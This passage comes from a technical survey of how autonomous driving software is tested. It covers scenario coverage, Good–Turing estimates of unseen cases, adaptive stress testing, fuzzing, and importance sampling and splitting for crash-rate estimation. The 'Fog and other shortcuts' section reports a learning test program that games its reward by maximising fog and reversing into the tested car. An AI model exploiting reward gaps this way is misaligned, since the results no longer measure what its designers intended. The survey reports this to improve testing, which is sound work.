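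This doesn't refute an assumption that is only meant to hold "very probably", but it does mean that the confidence level should allow for luck. Autoware.Universe passed all 36 cut-ins, completing 108 runs without a crash. By the $3/p$ rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that its average crash rate in those cases is below 2.8%.

Some failures also occur in a range of scenarios narrower than any reasonable neighbourhood. In a separate simulation of traffic as a whole, Liu and colleagues saw Autoware.Universe get stuck at a small roundabout, but only when an entering vehicle was in one particular position relative to the Autoware vehicle. If Autoware had passed a test with the other vehicle slightly further back, that pass would have counted as evidence that it would also pass in the position where it failed.

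Testers can't avoid assumptions of this kind entirely, because a finite number of runs can't cover every value in a continuous range. In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar also relies on assumptions about the driving system to argue that a selection of cases is sufficient. Testers can repeat cases, add runs between neighbouring cases that passed, and see how often the assumption fails.

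### Estimating what nobody has seen

Knowing how much of a list of scenarios has been tested is no help if the list is incomplete. But the data testers have collected contains some information about what is missing from the list.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters and sorts them into types, and 120 types appear exactly once. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new type at

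$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{encounters}} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

If one encounter is removed from the record of 10,000, its type will be absent from the other 9,999 only if that type appeared once in the full record. This is true of 120 encounters.

The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic and that one encounter has no effect on the next, so a fleet that moves to a new city has to start collecting data again. It doesn't measure how many unseen types there are or whether the car would handle them. At worst, the car would crash in all of them, adding 1.2 crashes per 100 encounters. That limit is too high to be useful for a car that should crash only a few times in a million miles. Lowering it to one in a million would take millions of recorded encounters with hardly any types seen only once, so rarity causes the same problem here as it does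 when counting crashes.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, accept that a new scenario type can always turn up. They therefore ask a narrower question, which is how much data testers need before they can be confident of having seen every type above a certain frequency. Their method builds on the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets somebody must buy to complete a set of cards. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, describe the steps:

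- Add one imaginary scenario type with a chosen probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and scale down the known types to make room for it.
- Draw scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has come up.
- Repeat this many times and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

For a probability of 1 in 1,000, Hauer and colleagues needed 2,991 scenarios with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. Both are almost exactly the 3,000 that the $3/p$ rule gives, and the number of known types seemed not to matter.

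Roßberg and colleagues found that the number of categories can greatly affect how many clips are needed. They had a neural network sort three-second clips of German motorway traffic into categories. When the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 1,000, completing the collection required 3,853 clips with 64 categories but 29,986 with 128, because finer categories are rarer and the collection isn't complete until the rarest one turns up. (By the $3/p$ rule, 29,986 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the rarest category probably held just one of the 9,841 clips used for training.) When the imaginary type had a probability of 1 in 100,000, it was itself the rarest, and about 300,000 clips were needed however many categories there were.

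The two results are therefore compatible, but the second makes it hard to call a data set complete. The same 9,841 clips are complete with 64 categories but incomplete with 128, and Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose between the two. They also balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane each made up about a third, so the category frequencies don't match those of real traffic.

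The coupon method ignores scenario types below its probability threshold, even when together they make up a noticeable share of traffic. Good–Turing accounts for them. For example, 1,000 scenario types that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 together make up 1% of traffic. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the coupon method could count a data set as complete without any of them. In 10,000 encounters, about 90 of them would appear exactly once, and Good–Turing would correctly estimate the missing share at about 0.9%.

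Even with a full set of scenario types, testers know little about the hard cases within each type. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) argue that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, because a drive that is demanding for one system may be irrelevant to another. They conclude that testers must derive new test cases for each new system.

### Labelling scenes and counting behaviours

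These measurements require sorting encounters into types, which is slow by hand. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automate the sorting for 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Their 68 conflict types, such as turning across another vehicle's path, come from a large American study of human drivers. A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes, and a vision-language model trained on those labelled the rest. A small network, SCOUT, was then trained to reproduce the labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

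Its labels are good enough to show which common conflicts a data set lacks. But on average, about one in five of the conflicts it reports is a false positive, and it misses about one in five real conflicts. These errors matter most for rare types, where a couple of false labels could make an empty category look covered.

A high coverage score can also come from tests that are of little use. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians beside a straight road and counted how many different situations and actions they produced. Pedestrians who moved at random had by far the highest action coverage. But with one pedestrian on the road, only 3.8% of their tests were useful, meaning that the pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid them, compared with 16% for pedestrians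 trained by trial and error. The coverage comparison is slightly unfair to the trained pedestrians, because each test stopped as soon as it became useful, leaving them less time for other actions.

### When a generated scene counts as evidence

Generative simulators, which generate traffic or camera images during a run, make it easy to fill such tables without testing anything. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts coverage in three ways. Requested coverage is what the tester asked for, realised coverage is what the simulator produced, and valid coverage includes only runs that are plausible and not repeats. If a tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only cars in it, the run adds nothing to the rainy-night category.

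The number of dangerous-looking events can be much larger than the number of genuine failures. Of 1,219 such events from one traffic simulator, Cui and colleagues classed 690 as artefacts, such as emergency stops caused by a break in the simulated map. When they picked 100 events for coverage alone, they got 58 artefacts and 17 genuine failures. With their own selection rule, they got 99 genuine failures and no artefacts, with only slightly lower coverage. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the rule penalises suspected artefacts using the same labels that determine the final score.

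The labels are the weak part, since two rounds of labelling 141 events agreed exactly on only 41% of them. The artefact labels matched perfectly, and most of the disagreement was about which failures were repeats. Repeats matter because *WM-Cov* uses the discovery of new kinds of failure to decide when to stop. Testing may end once a recent batch of runs has added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the margin of error on the estimated failure probability is narrow enough, artefacts are rare, and no required category is empty.

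Stopping tests when the discovery curve flattens is a sensible way to save computer time. But a flat curve doesn't show that the car has no failures left to find, because the curve also flattens when the simulator stops generating new kinds of scenarios.

### Variables that nobody named

The main objection to all these measures is that they cover only the variables somebody thought to record. A tester can try every gap and speed difference in tiny steps and never test with the sun low. Roßberg and colleagues make this point about descriptive tags. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses such tags to check whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the operating domain. Experts write the tags, and a scenario that no tag describes cannot show up as missing.

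A coverage table shows untested combinations of familiar factors, such as a sudden cut-in with glare, but it can't show a factor missing from its list.

Another option is to let software find the categories, as Roßberg and colleagues do. But their network received only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a cut-in against low sun would be put in the same category as the same cut-in under cloud. Good–Turing estimation has the same limitation. Unseen types don't have to be named, but the method does require a rule for recognising a new type, and glare will never count as new if the rule doesn't take the sun into account.

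A more promising approach is to look for cases that give different results when repeated. When a car passes a case twice and crashes the third time, either its behaviour is partly random or something that the parameters don't describe has changed between runs. On a test track, this could be the angle of the sun, and testers might notice it by comparing the recordings. In a simulator, only the things its developers chose to vary can differ between runs. The method also works only if the undescribed condition occurs during at least one test, which may take a great many runs if the condition is rare.

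## Searching simulations for failures

A search uses the result of each simulated run to choose another that is more likely to end in failure. This concentrates the tests, whereas coverage measures spread them over a set of situations. The search gives engineers specific crashes that they can replay, explain and fix.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing began as a way to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A search program controls whatever would otherwise be random in the simulation, in this case the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensor readings. It looks for the most likely sequence of these disturbances that ends in a crash:

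$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a collision}$$

Here $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $p$ comes from a model of how pedestrians and sensors usually behave. The program learns by repetition:

1. It resets the simulator to a fixed starting position.
2. At each step it picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it, the driving system responds, and the simulator reports whether the car has hit anyone.
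3. The program loses a little reward for each unlikely disturbance, and a great deal if time runs out without a collision.
4. It adjusts its choices to raise the total reward, then starts again.

The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M$ measures how unusual the disturbance is and, for a single disturbance, equals its distance from the average in standard deviations. The term in $d$ steers the program towards a collision before it has found one, because ending 2 metres from a pedestrian costs less than ending 10 metres away.

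Suppose a car is 27 metres from a crossing and travelling at 11 metres per second. It can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared but, like the one Koren and colleagues tested, it ignores pedestrians until they are in the road. A pedestrian 2 metres from the kerb is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. (These numbers are invented, and the sensors work perfectly.)

- **No disturbance.** The pedestrian steps off the kerb after 1.43 seconds, when the car is 11.3 metres away. The car has to brake at 5.4 metres per second squared and stops in time. If the run ends with the two 3 metres apart, the reward is −13,000.
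- **A slight delay.** The program slows the pedestrian by 0.6 metres per second squared for the first half-second. The pedestrian now steps off after 1.75 seconds, when the car is only 7.75 metres away and would have to brake at 7.8. The car hits the pedestrian at about 5 metres per second. If the standard deviation is 0.3, this disturbance has an $M$ of 2 and the reward is −1.1.
- **A collision with a stopped car.** The program lets the car stop, then makes the pedestrian turn and walk into it. If that takes eight disturbances with an $M$ of 3, the reward is −11.1.

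The program would therefore favour the slight delay, which also shows engineers that the car should watch people on the pavement as well as in the road. Koren and colleagues drew the same lesson from one of their three scenarios, in which the pedestrian started further back and a collision required almost no disturbance.

Koren and colleagues compared two ways of learning which disturbances cause a crash. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the disturbances tried so far and explores the promising branches further, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to pick the disturbances. With one pedestrian starting near the kerb, the network needed 800,000 simulator steps and a single tree search took about 4.9 million on average. The researchers multiplied the tree search figure by 100 to allow for repeated runs, which gave 491 million. The network also found a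 more likely crash than tree search did in all three scenarios.

The failure that the search scores as "most likely" may not be the most probable one. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, as Koren and colleagues assume, four disturbances of one standard deviation are about 400 times as likely as a single disturbance of four standard deviations with no others. Yet the reward is −2.8 for the four small disturbances and −1.6 for the single large one, so the search favours the less likely case. The simulated pedestrians also hold their course on average, whatever the car does, which real people may not.

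The car in these experiments ran a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a research formula for following other traffic. Koren and colleagues knew the car was unsafe and wanted to find out whether the search would reveal this, so the results are not evidence about commercial cars. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents the method as a way to find failures without simplifying the scenario.

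### Scoring how close a run came to breaking a rule

Other searches score each run by how close the car came to breaking a rule. *LawBreaker* (2022) does this for traffic laws by fuzzing, which means running software on many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. It starts with random scenarios and a list of ways a car could break a given law. Each run gets a score for every violation not yet found, and the score reaches zero when the car commits that violation. The program builds new scenarios from the run that came closest to each violation. When a violation occurs, the program saves the scenario and removes that violation from the list.

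Suppose the rule is to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room, and the score is 1.5 minus the smallest distance between the car and the cyclist during the run. Overtaking at 4 metres scores −2.5 and overtaking at 2 metres scores −0.5, so the program changes the second scenario next. Without the score, both runs would count as passes and the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

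A search guided by a rule score can find failures that involve no collision. But if the score measures only how close the car comes to breaking a rule, the search can find violations that would almost never happen in traffic. Adaptive stress testing also penalises unlikely behaviour, which requires a model of what is likely.

### Vehicles that respond to the tested car

*A Real-time Critical-scenario-generation Framework for Testing Autonomous Driving System* (Xie, Dai and Zhang, 2022) describes a search meant to eventually run against real hardware, which cannot rewind to an earlier moment. Every 0.05 seconds, the software predicts where the tested car and a vehicle cutting in will be after each manoeuvre the other vehicle could make. It picks the manoeuvre that brings them closest to a chosen target state, bumper to bumper at the same speed. Matching the speeds makes the encounter dangerous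 but keeps a collision avoidable. After each run, the software adjusts how much weight it gives to position, heading and speed.

The system Xie and colleagues tested was again research software, a textbook model of adaptive cruise control in MATLAB. The tested car started at 70 km/h and the other vehicle within 10 km/h of that speed. In one example, the search produced a usable scenario after 470 steps, or 23.5 seconds of simulated driving. Across all the starting conditions, reinforcement learning typically needed about 16 times as many steps as the search. The search's median score was 0.94, against 0.87 for each of two rival methods, but this score measures closeness to the target that the search itself aims for. These results show that the software can stage near misses quickly, but not that it finds more faults in the cruise control.

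*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) searches for faults in a complete driving system, Baidu's open-source Apollo 8.0, running in the LGSVL simulator with its perception, prediction and planning software switched on. The surrounding vehicles manoeuvre according to the tested car's position. For example, one alongside it changes lanes towards it, and one directly ahead slows down. Between runs, a genetic algorithm keeps the most promising scenarios and alters or combines their starting positions, weather and time of day. Runs score higher if Apollo comes close to another vehicle or an illegal line, or ends far from its destination.

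Lu and colleagues ran AdvFuzz, a random method and three earlier search methods for 12 hours each on the same two-lane road. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

| Method | Scenarios run | Violations | Violations caused by Apollo | Types of violation caused by Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 900 | 92 | 5 (5%) | 2 |
| NSGAII-DT | 922 | 211 | 13 (6%) | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 566 | 260 | 37 (14%) | 5 |
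| AutoFuzz | 917 | 163 | 28 (17%) | 6 |
| AdvFuzz | 708 | 540 | 470 (87%) | 10 |

In one type of failure, two other vehicles collided and stopped, and Apollo perceived them as a single vehicle and drove into the one it had missed. Simulations of a four-lane motorway revealed four more types. Apollo is much closer to a commercial product than the driver models above, but these results are for its public release and may not apply to the software in Baidu's taxis.

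### Searching with knowledge of the planner

Most searches treat the driving system as a black box. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) instead read the code of Apollo 7.0's planner, which sorts each moment into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights. They found 80 permitted transitions between scenes (including staying in the same scene) and were able to test 30. Combining these with the possible behaviours of one other vehicle gave 712 starting scenarios, which a guided search expanded into 20,635 test cases.

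The search found 520 hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 156 distinct cases and then, by hand, into 15 root causes. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the others, the car got stuck or failed to complete a task such as an emergency stop.

One of the faults occurred at stop signs. Apollo stops by placing a virtual wall in front of itself, and only the stop-sign scene can remove that wall. If the car replanned its route just after its front had crossed the stop line, the planner switched to the lane-following scene, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again. Another fault came from a lane-change rule that allowed at most 3.8 metres between lane centres, on a road where Apollo measured 3.88 metres. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared with no apparent side effects, which is good evidence that they had identified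 those causes correctly.

### Crashes no driver could avoid

Rewarding a search program for any collision does not steer it toward collisions that the car could have avoided. In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier search that produced 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues studied the problem at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians, again using a research driver model. They counted a failure when the lead car came too close to a pedestrian or the other car. Ordinary adaptive stress testing found 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. Corso and colleagues then added a reward for failures unlike those already found. Pedestrians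 still caused 15 of the next 25, but in four the lead car braked too little, and in six the second car followed too closely.

In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues rewarded only collisions in which the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. In most of the resulting crashes, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. One of the two changes addresses the variety of failures found and the other addresses the car's blame for them. The researchers left combining them for later work.

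Fault rules can also assign blame wrongly. In AdvFuzz, a vehicle that changes lanes is at fault if it collides while still moving across. If it has finished the change and Apollo then hits it from behind, Apollo is at fault, however little room the vehicle left. A crash after an infeasible cut-in, with a gap of 5 metres and a speed difference of 15 metres per second, would count against Apollo, so some of the 470 violations may have been unavoidable. The comparison with the other searches is also slightly uneven, because two of the researchers judged the other searches' crashes by hand.

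In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a reference driver instead. After a crash, they rerun the scenario with the attacking vehicle on the same path, but replace the tested system with a model of the "careful and competent" driver in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the crash, the tested system was at fault, but if the model crashes too, the scenario is weak evidence against the system.

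Their generator, CARS, switches the attacking role to whichever nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat, and trains it to approach steadily instead of swerving suddenly into the car. Under the UN-based model, 88.7% of the resulting collisions were avoidable, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier generator tested and 7.3% for the worst. The result for CARS varied somewhat with the choice of reference driver. It was 79.7% and 97.1% under two other models, and 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three.

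This seems fairer than assigning blame by position alone. But as in log replay, the attacking vehicle can't react, so the rerun shows only that a careful driver would have avoided a vehicle following that exact path. The UN-based reference driver also can't steer, only brake, which may be one reason the avoidable share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where vehicles approach from the side. All the tested systems were research planners, and the scenarios included no pedestrians or cyclists.

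### Fog and other shortcuts

A search can also exploit gaps in the reward or the simulator. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) let a learning program control the weather, the time of day and one other vehicle in tests of an earlier version of Apollo. The program earned 100 points for a collision and fewer for a short time-to-collision (the distance between the vehicles divided by their difference in speed). It learned to set the fog to its maximum, and Apollo stopped because it could no longer read the traffic lights.

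Cho and Behl thought stopping was logically correct, although a sudden stop could lead to a collision from behind. Their formula may have encouraged this result because it ignores direction, so a vehicle driving away from a stopped Apollo could score as highly as one driving towards it.

They then fixed the other vehicle's route and let the program set only its speed, including negative speeds. The vehicle moved out of Apollo's way, waited until Apollo was right behind it, and reversed into Apollo, which detected the movement too late. Testers could rule out both scenarios by limiting fog to the operating domain and forbidding vehicles to reverse in traffic. But drivers do occasionally reverse without looking, so banning it may also exclude a real hazard.

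Searches can give a distorted picture of crashes even without such tricks. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones that companies had reported in California, all with the car driving itself. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection built by searching for failures of Apollo on a San Francisco map.

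| Share of collisions | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| After dark, with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Rear-end | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Sideswipe | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| With a pedestrian | 10.1% | 0.4% |

The split between rain and sunshine is even because the search used only those two kinds of weather and gave them equal weight. The real figures don't show that rain is harmless either, because the reports leave out how much the companies drove in it. The real data cover several companies' cars, whereas every simulated case used Apollo.

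When Song and colleagues ignored frequency and compared individual crashes, the simulated and real sets looked much more alike. The simulated crashes had 24 combinations of weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type, and 17 of these also occurred in the real data. But the simulated set lacked the other 23 of the 40 combinations in the real data. Two crashes can also match on all five labels and still differ in speed, movement and cause.

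DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator could throw vehicles into the air after a collision and changed the weather instantly. They recommend using several simulators. If a crash happens in only one of them, testers should find out whether the fault lies in the car or the simulator.

### Counting failures, or finding none

The AdvFuzz comparison shows why a count of failures does not measure the crash rate. The same version of Apollo, on the same road and in the same 12 hours, caused from 5 to 470 violations depending on the search method. Repeated failures with the same cause also inflate the count. Kim and colleagues reduced 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 causes.

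Most searches also don't record the probabilities that importance sampling would need to correct such a count. Even a perfect search for the most likely crash wouldn't give the total probability of a crash. If the most likely sequence leading to a crash has a probability of one in a billion, a million other sequences at one in ten billion each would raise the total to about one in 10,000.

If a search finds no failures, the car may be safe or the search may have missed the scenarios in which it fails. AdvFuzz found ten types of violation by Apollo and the random method found two, so a tester who used only random scenarios would have missed most of them. SafePlanner's tests reached 63% of the decisions in the planner's code and included only one other vehicle, which always travelled in the same direction as Apollo.

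Scores based on distance also give little help in finding a fault like the one at the stop sign, which depends on exactly when the car replans its route. Reducing the distance to another vehicle doesn't make that timing more likely, so the search is little better than random testing. If such a fault occurs in one scenario in a million, 20,635 random runs have about a 2% chance of finding it.

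## Estimating crash rates by sampling danger more often

Importance sampling also makes crashes common in the simulator. Unlike most searches, it tracks how common each crash would be in real traffic, so testers can estimate the real crash rate from the results.

### Weighting each test

Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of a case $x$ and $c(x)$ the chance that the car crashes in it. A tester draws cases from some other distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the crash rate unchanged:

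$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from $q$, in which each crash counts in proportion to its importance weight $w = p/q$. After $n$ tests the estimate is therefore

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole set of tests equals the true rate. This requires $q$ to give some chance to every case in which the car can crash. A case that $q$ never draws drops out of the sum, and the estimate is then too low however many tests the tester runs.

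Suppose a car has one kind of failure, with a natural probability of one in a million, and sampling from $q$ produces it once in a hundred tests. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. In 10,000 tests the failure appears about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million. The count of 100 varies by about 10 either way, so the error is about 10%. Simple random testing has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{np}$, so it would need 100 million tests to be as accurate.

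### A failure the sampler almost never draws

Suppose the car also has a second failure, as common in traffic as the first, in a situation the tester thought harmless, and $q$ draws it once in 100 million tests. A run of 10,000 tests then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The tester will almost certainly report a failure rate of one in a million, with a stated error of 10%, when the true rate is two in a million.

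The estimate is still unbiased, but that doesn't help. If the second failure does turn up, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 1%, which is 5,000 times the true rate. One estimate this high in every 10,000 balances all the estimates that are too low. To estimate the second failure's probability to within 10%, the tester would need 10 billion tests from $q$, a hundred times as many as simple random testing needs.

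The reported error stays small because the tester calculates it only from the weights that came up, which did not include the weight of 100. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against relying on this observed variance. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the observed variance can fail to reveal a severe underestimate. In their example, a normally distributed disturbance causes a failure if it is large enough in either direction, but the tester samples around the failures in only one direction.

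For example, suppose a car crashes if it overestimates the gap ahead by 4 standard deviations, or if it underestimates the gap by 3 and brakes sharply in front of another vehicle. The underestimate is about 43 times as common as the overestimate. If the tester draws errors from a normal distribution centred on the overestimate, 10,000 tests will give an estimated crash probability of about 3 in 100,000, with a reported error of 2%, although the true probability is 138 in 100,000.

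Testers can draw half of their cases from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at 2 or below. This prevents the absurdly high estimates, but 10,000 tests would still have only a 0.5% chance of including the second failure in the earlier example.

Missing a failure barely changes the estimated crash rate if the failure is rare enough. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) therefore argues that a sampler doesn't always have to cover every important failure region. If the second failure had a natural probability of one in 100 million, missing it would lower the estimate by only 1%. But a tester who hasn't found a failure usually can't tell how common it is.

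Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper limit on the crash rate instead of the rate itself. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure and probably some safe cases, then sample around the most likely point in each part of that region. Their guarantee requires that any case more extreme than a failing one also fails. There is reason to doubt this, because in Li and colleagues' consistency tests, passing a harder case did not always mean passing easier ones.

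### Why the weights multiply

A stretch of traffic involves many decisions by many drivers. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, write its probability as a product over time steps, and they assume that the vehicles act independently within each step. The importance weight is a ratio of two such products, so it is itself a product:

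$$w = \prod_t \prod_j \frac{p(u_{j,t} \mid s_t)}{q(u_{j,t} \mid s_t)}$$

Here $u_{j,t}$ is what vehicle $j$ does at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the traffic situation at that moment.

Suppose drivers naturally brake in 1% of their decisions, and the tester raises this to 10% for every vehicle at every step. A decision to brake has a weight of 0.1 and any other decision has a weight of 1.1. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 1.09. If $N$ of these decisions do not affect whether a crash happens, they multiply the variance of the estimate by about $1.09^N$.

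In the first example, ten irrelevant decisions would raise the error from 10% to 15%, and a hundred would raise it to more than 700%. After 107 decisions, importance sampling would need as many tests as simple random testing. Five vehicles that each make one decision a second would reach that point in 22 seconds.

The variance somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it depends heavily on very large weights that most sets of tests don't include. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the number of tests needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the natural distribution of failures. By this measure, each irrelevant decision in the example raises the number of tests by about 7% instead of 9%, which still compounds quickly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case in which the variance is infinite but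 the divergence is finite, so a finite number of tests can still give a good estimate.

Testers can limit how much the weights vary by changing the probabilities of only the manoeuvres that matter to the crash rate. The others keep their natural probabilities and so have a weight of exactly 1. This is the reason to apply importance sampling manoeuvre by manoeuvre, as Liu and colleagues do.

### The cross-entropy method

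The ideal sampling distribution would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every test would then have the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so a single test would give the exact answer. But nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the crash rate. The cross-entropy method approximates it in stages, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did in their first experiment:

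1. Draw 5,000 cases from the current sampling distribution and simulate them.
2. Score each run by its shortest time-to-collision and keep the most dangerous 1%.
3. Weight those runs by $p/q$ and adjust the sampling distribution so that it draws similar cases more often.
4. Repeat this 100 times, choose the version that produced the most dangerous runs, and draw 100,000 new cases from it for the estimate.

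The simulated road was a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California, where the tested car drove among five others. O'Kelly and colleagues chose the ranges of starting positions, headings and speeds themselves. They trained several neural networks to represent the other drivers by imitating recorded traffic from the same road. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 parameters in the networks' last layer. Each draw from this distribution gave a slightly different style of human driving.

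The tests covered two research driving systems, both neural networks, one relying mainly on lidar and the other also using camera images. The sampler learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as in simple random testing. This gain is far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving in the first example, partly because they kept the sampler close to ordinary traffic. The sampler could shift the average of each of the 404 parameters by at most 0.01, which kept the drivers realistic and the weights stable.

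Sampling dangerous events more often did not always make the estimate more precise. For the lidar system, the cross-entropy method cut the variance by a factor of about 2.5 at the shortest time-to-collision, 0.14 seconds, but made no real difference at 0.20 seconds. The table shows the results for the camera system, with 50,000 runs for each estimate.

| Time-to-collision at or below | Cross-entropy: events per 100,000 runs | Simple random testing: events per 100,000 runs |
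|---|---|---|
| 0.22 seconds | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 seconds | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 seconds | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 seconds | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

All four cross-entropy estimates are 33% to 56% lower. This may be chance, because the four results aren't independent, since a run that falls below 0.22 seconds also counts in the other three rows. But a sampler that missed one kind of dangerous event would produce the same pattern, and its smaller reported errors would not rule that out. O'Kelly and colleagues could check the estimates for the lidar system better, because they also tested it in 1.3 million simple runs. The cross-entropy estimates mostly agreed with those runs, although one was about 2.5 standard errors too low.

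### Copying the runs that come closest

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $f$ be a safety score for a run, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and let $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$ be thresholds that end at failure. Then

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(f < L_1)\,P(f < L_2 \mid f < L_1)\cdots P(f < L_K \mid f < L_{K-1})$$

The tester runs a batch of cases, discards the safest and replaces them with altered copies of the others, so that every case in the batch has passed the first danger threshold. The tester repeats this until the batch reaches failure, then multiplies the shares of runs that passed each threshold to estimate the crash rate. The method is adaptive because the scores in each batch determine the next threshold.

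If 10% of runs pass each of six thresholds, the crash probability is one in a million. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 5,400 runs per threshold, or about 32,000 in total, provided the copied runs are as varied as newly drawn ones. A failure ten times rarer needs only one more threshold, whereas simple random testing would need ten times as many runs. Splitting, like importance sampling, can still miss a particular kind of failure if no run in the early batches is heading towards it.

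Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, combined splitting with a learned sampler to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's motorway driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure every 1,250 simulated miles, using about a hundredth of the runs standard methods would need. At that rate, the 10 million miles OpenPilot had driven on real roads would have included about 8,000 failures, yet the researchers noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The human drivers who supervise OpenPilot may have prevented most crashes, or the simulator may have been harder to drive in than real roads.

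In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) use a temporal monitor, which is software that checks a rule over time, to calculate after every step how close a simulated run has come to breaking a traffic rule. Their program copies a dangerous run up to the moment it first passed a threshold for closeness, including whatever had already gone wrong, then simulates the rest again with new random errors.

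In the test, a car on a three-lane motorway has to change lanes to avoid a stationary obstacle while two slower vehicles move across ahead of it. Each run lasts four seconds. Only the car's perception errors vary between runs, and these come from a model of how a real lidar detector misses or misplaces vehicles. Splitting began with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest at each stage. The table shows average violations per 10,000 runs over five repetitions, next to a reference figure from 100,000 simple runs.

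| Rule | Reference | Simple random testing, 250 runs | Cross-entropy | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 91 | 120 | 0.07 | 88 |
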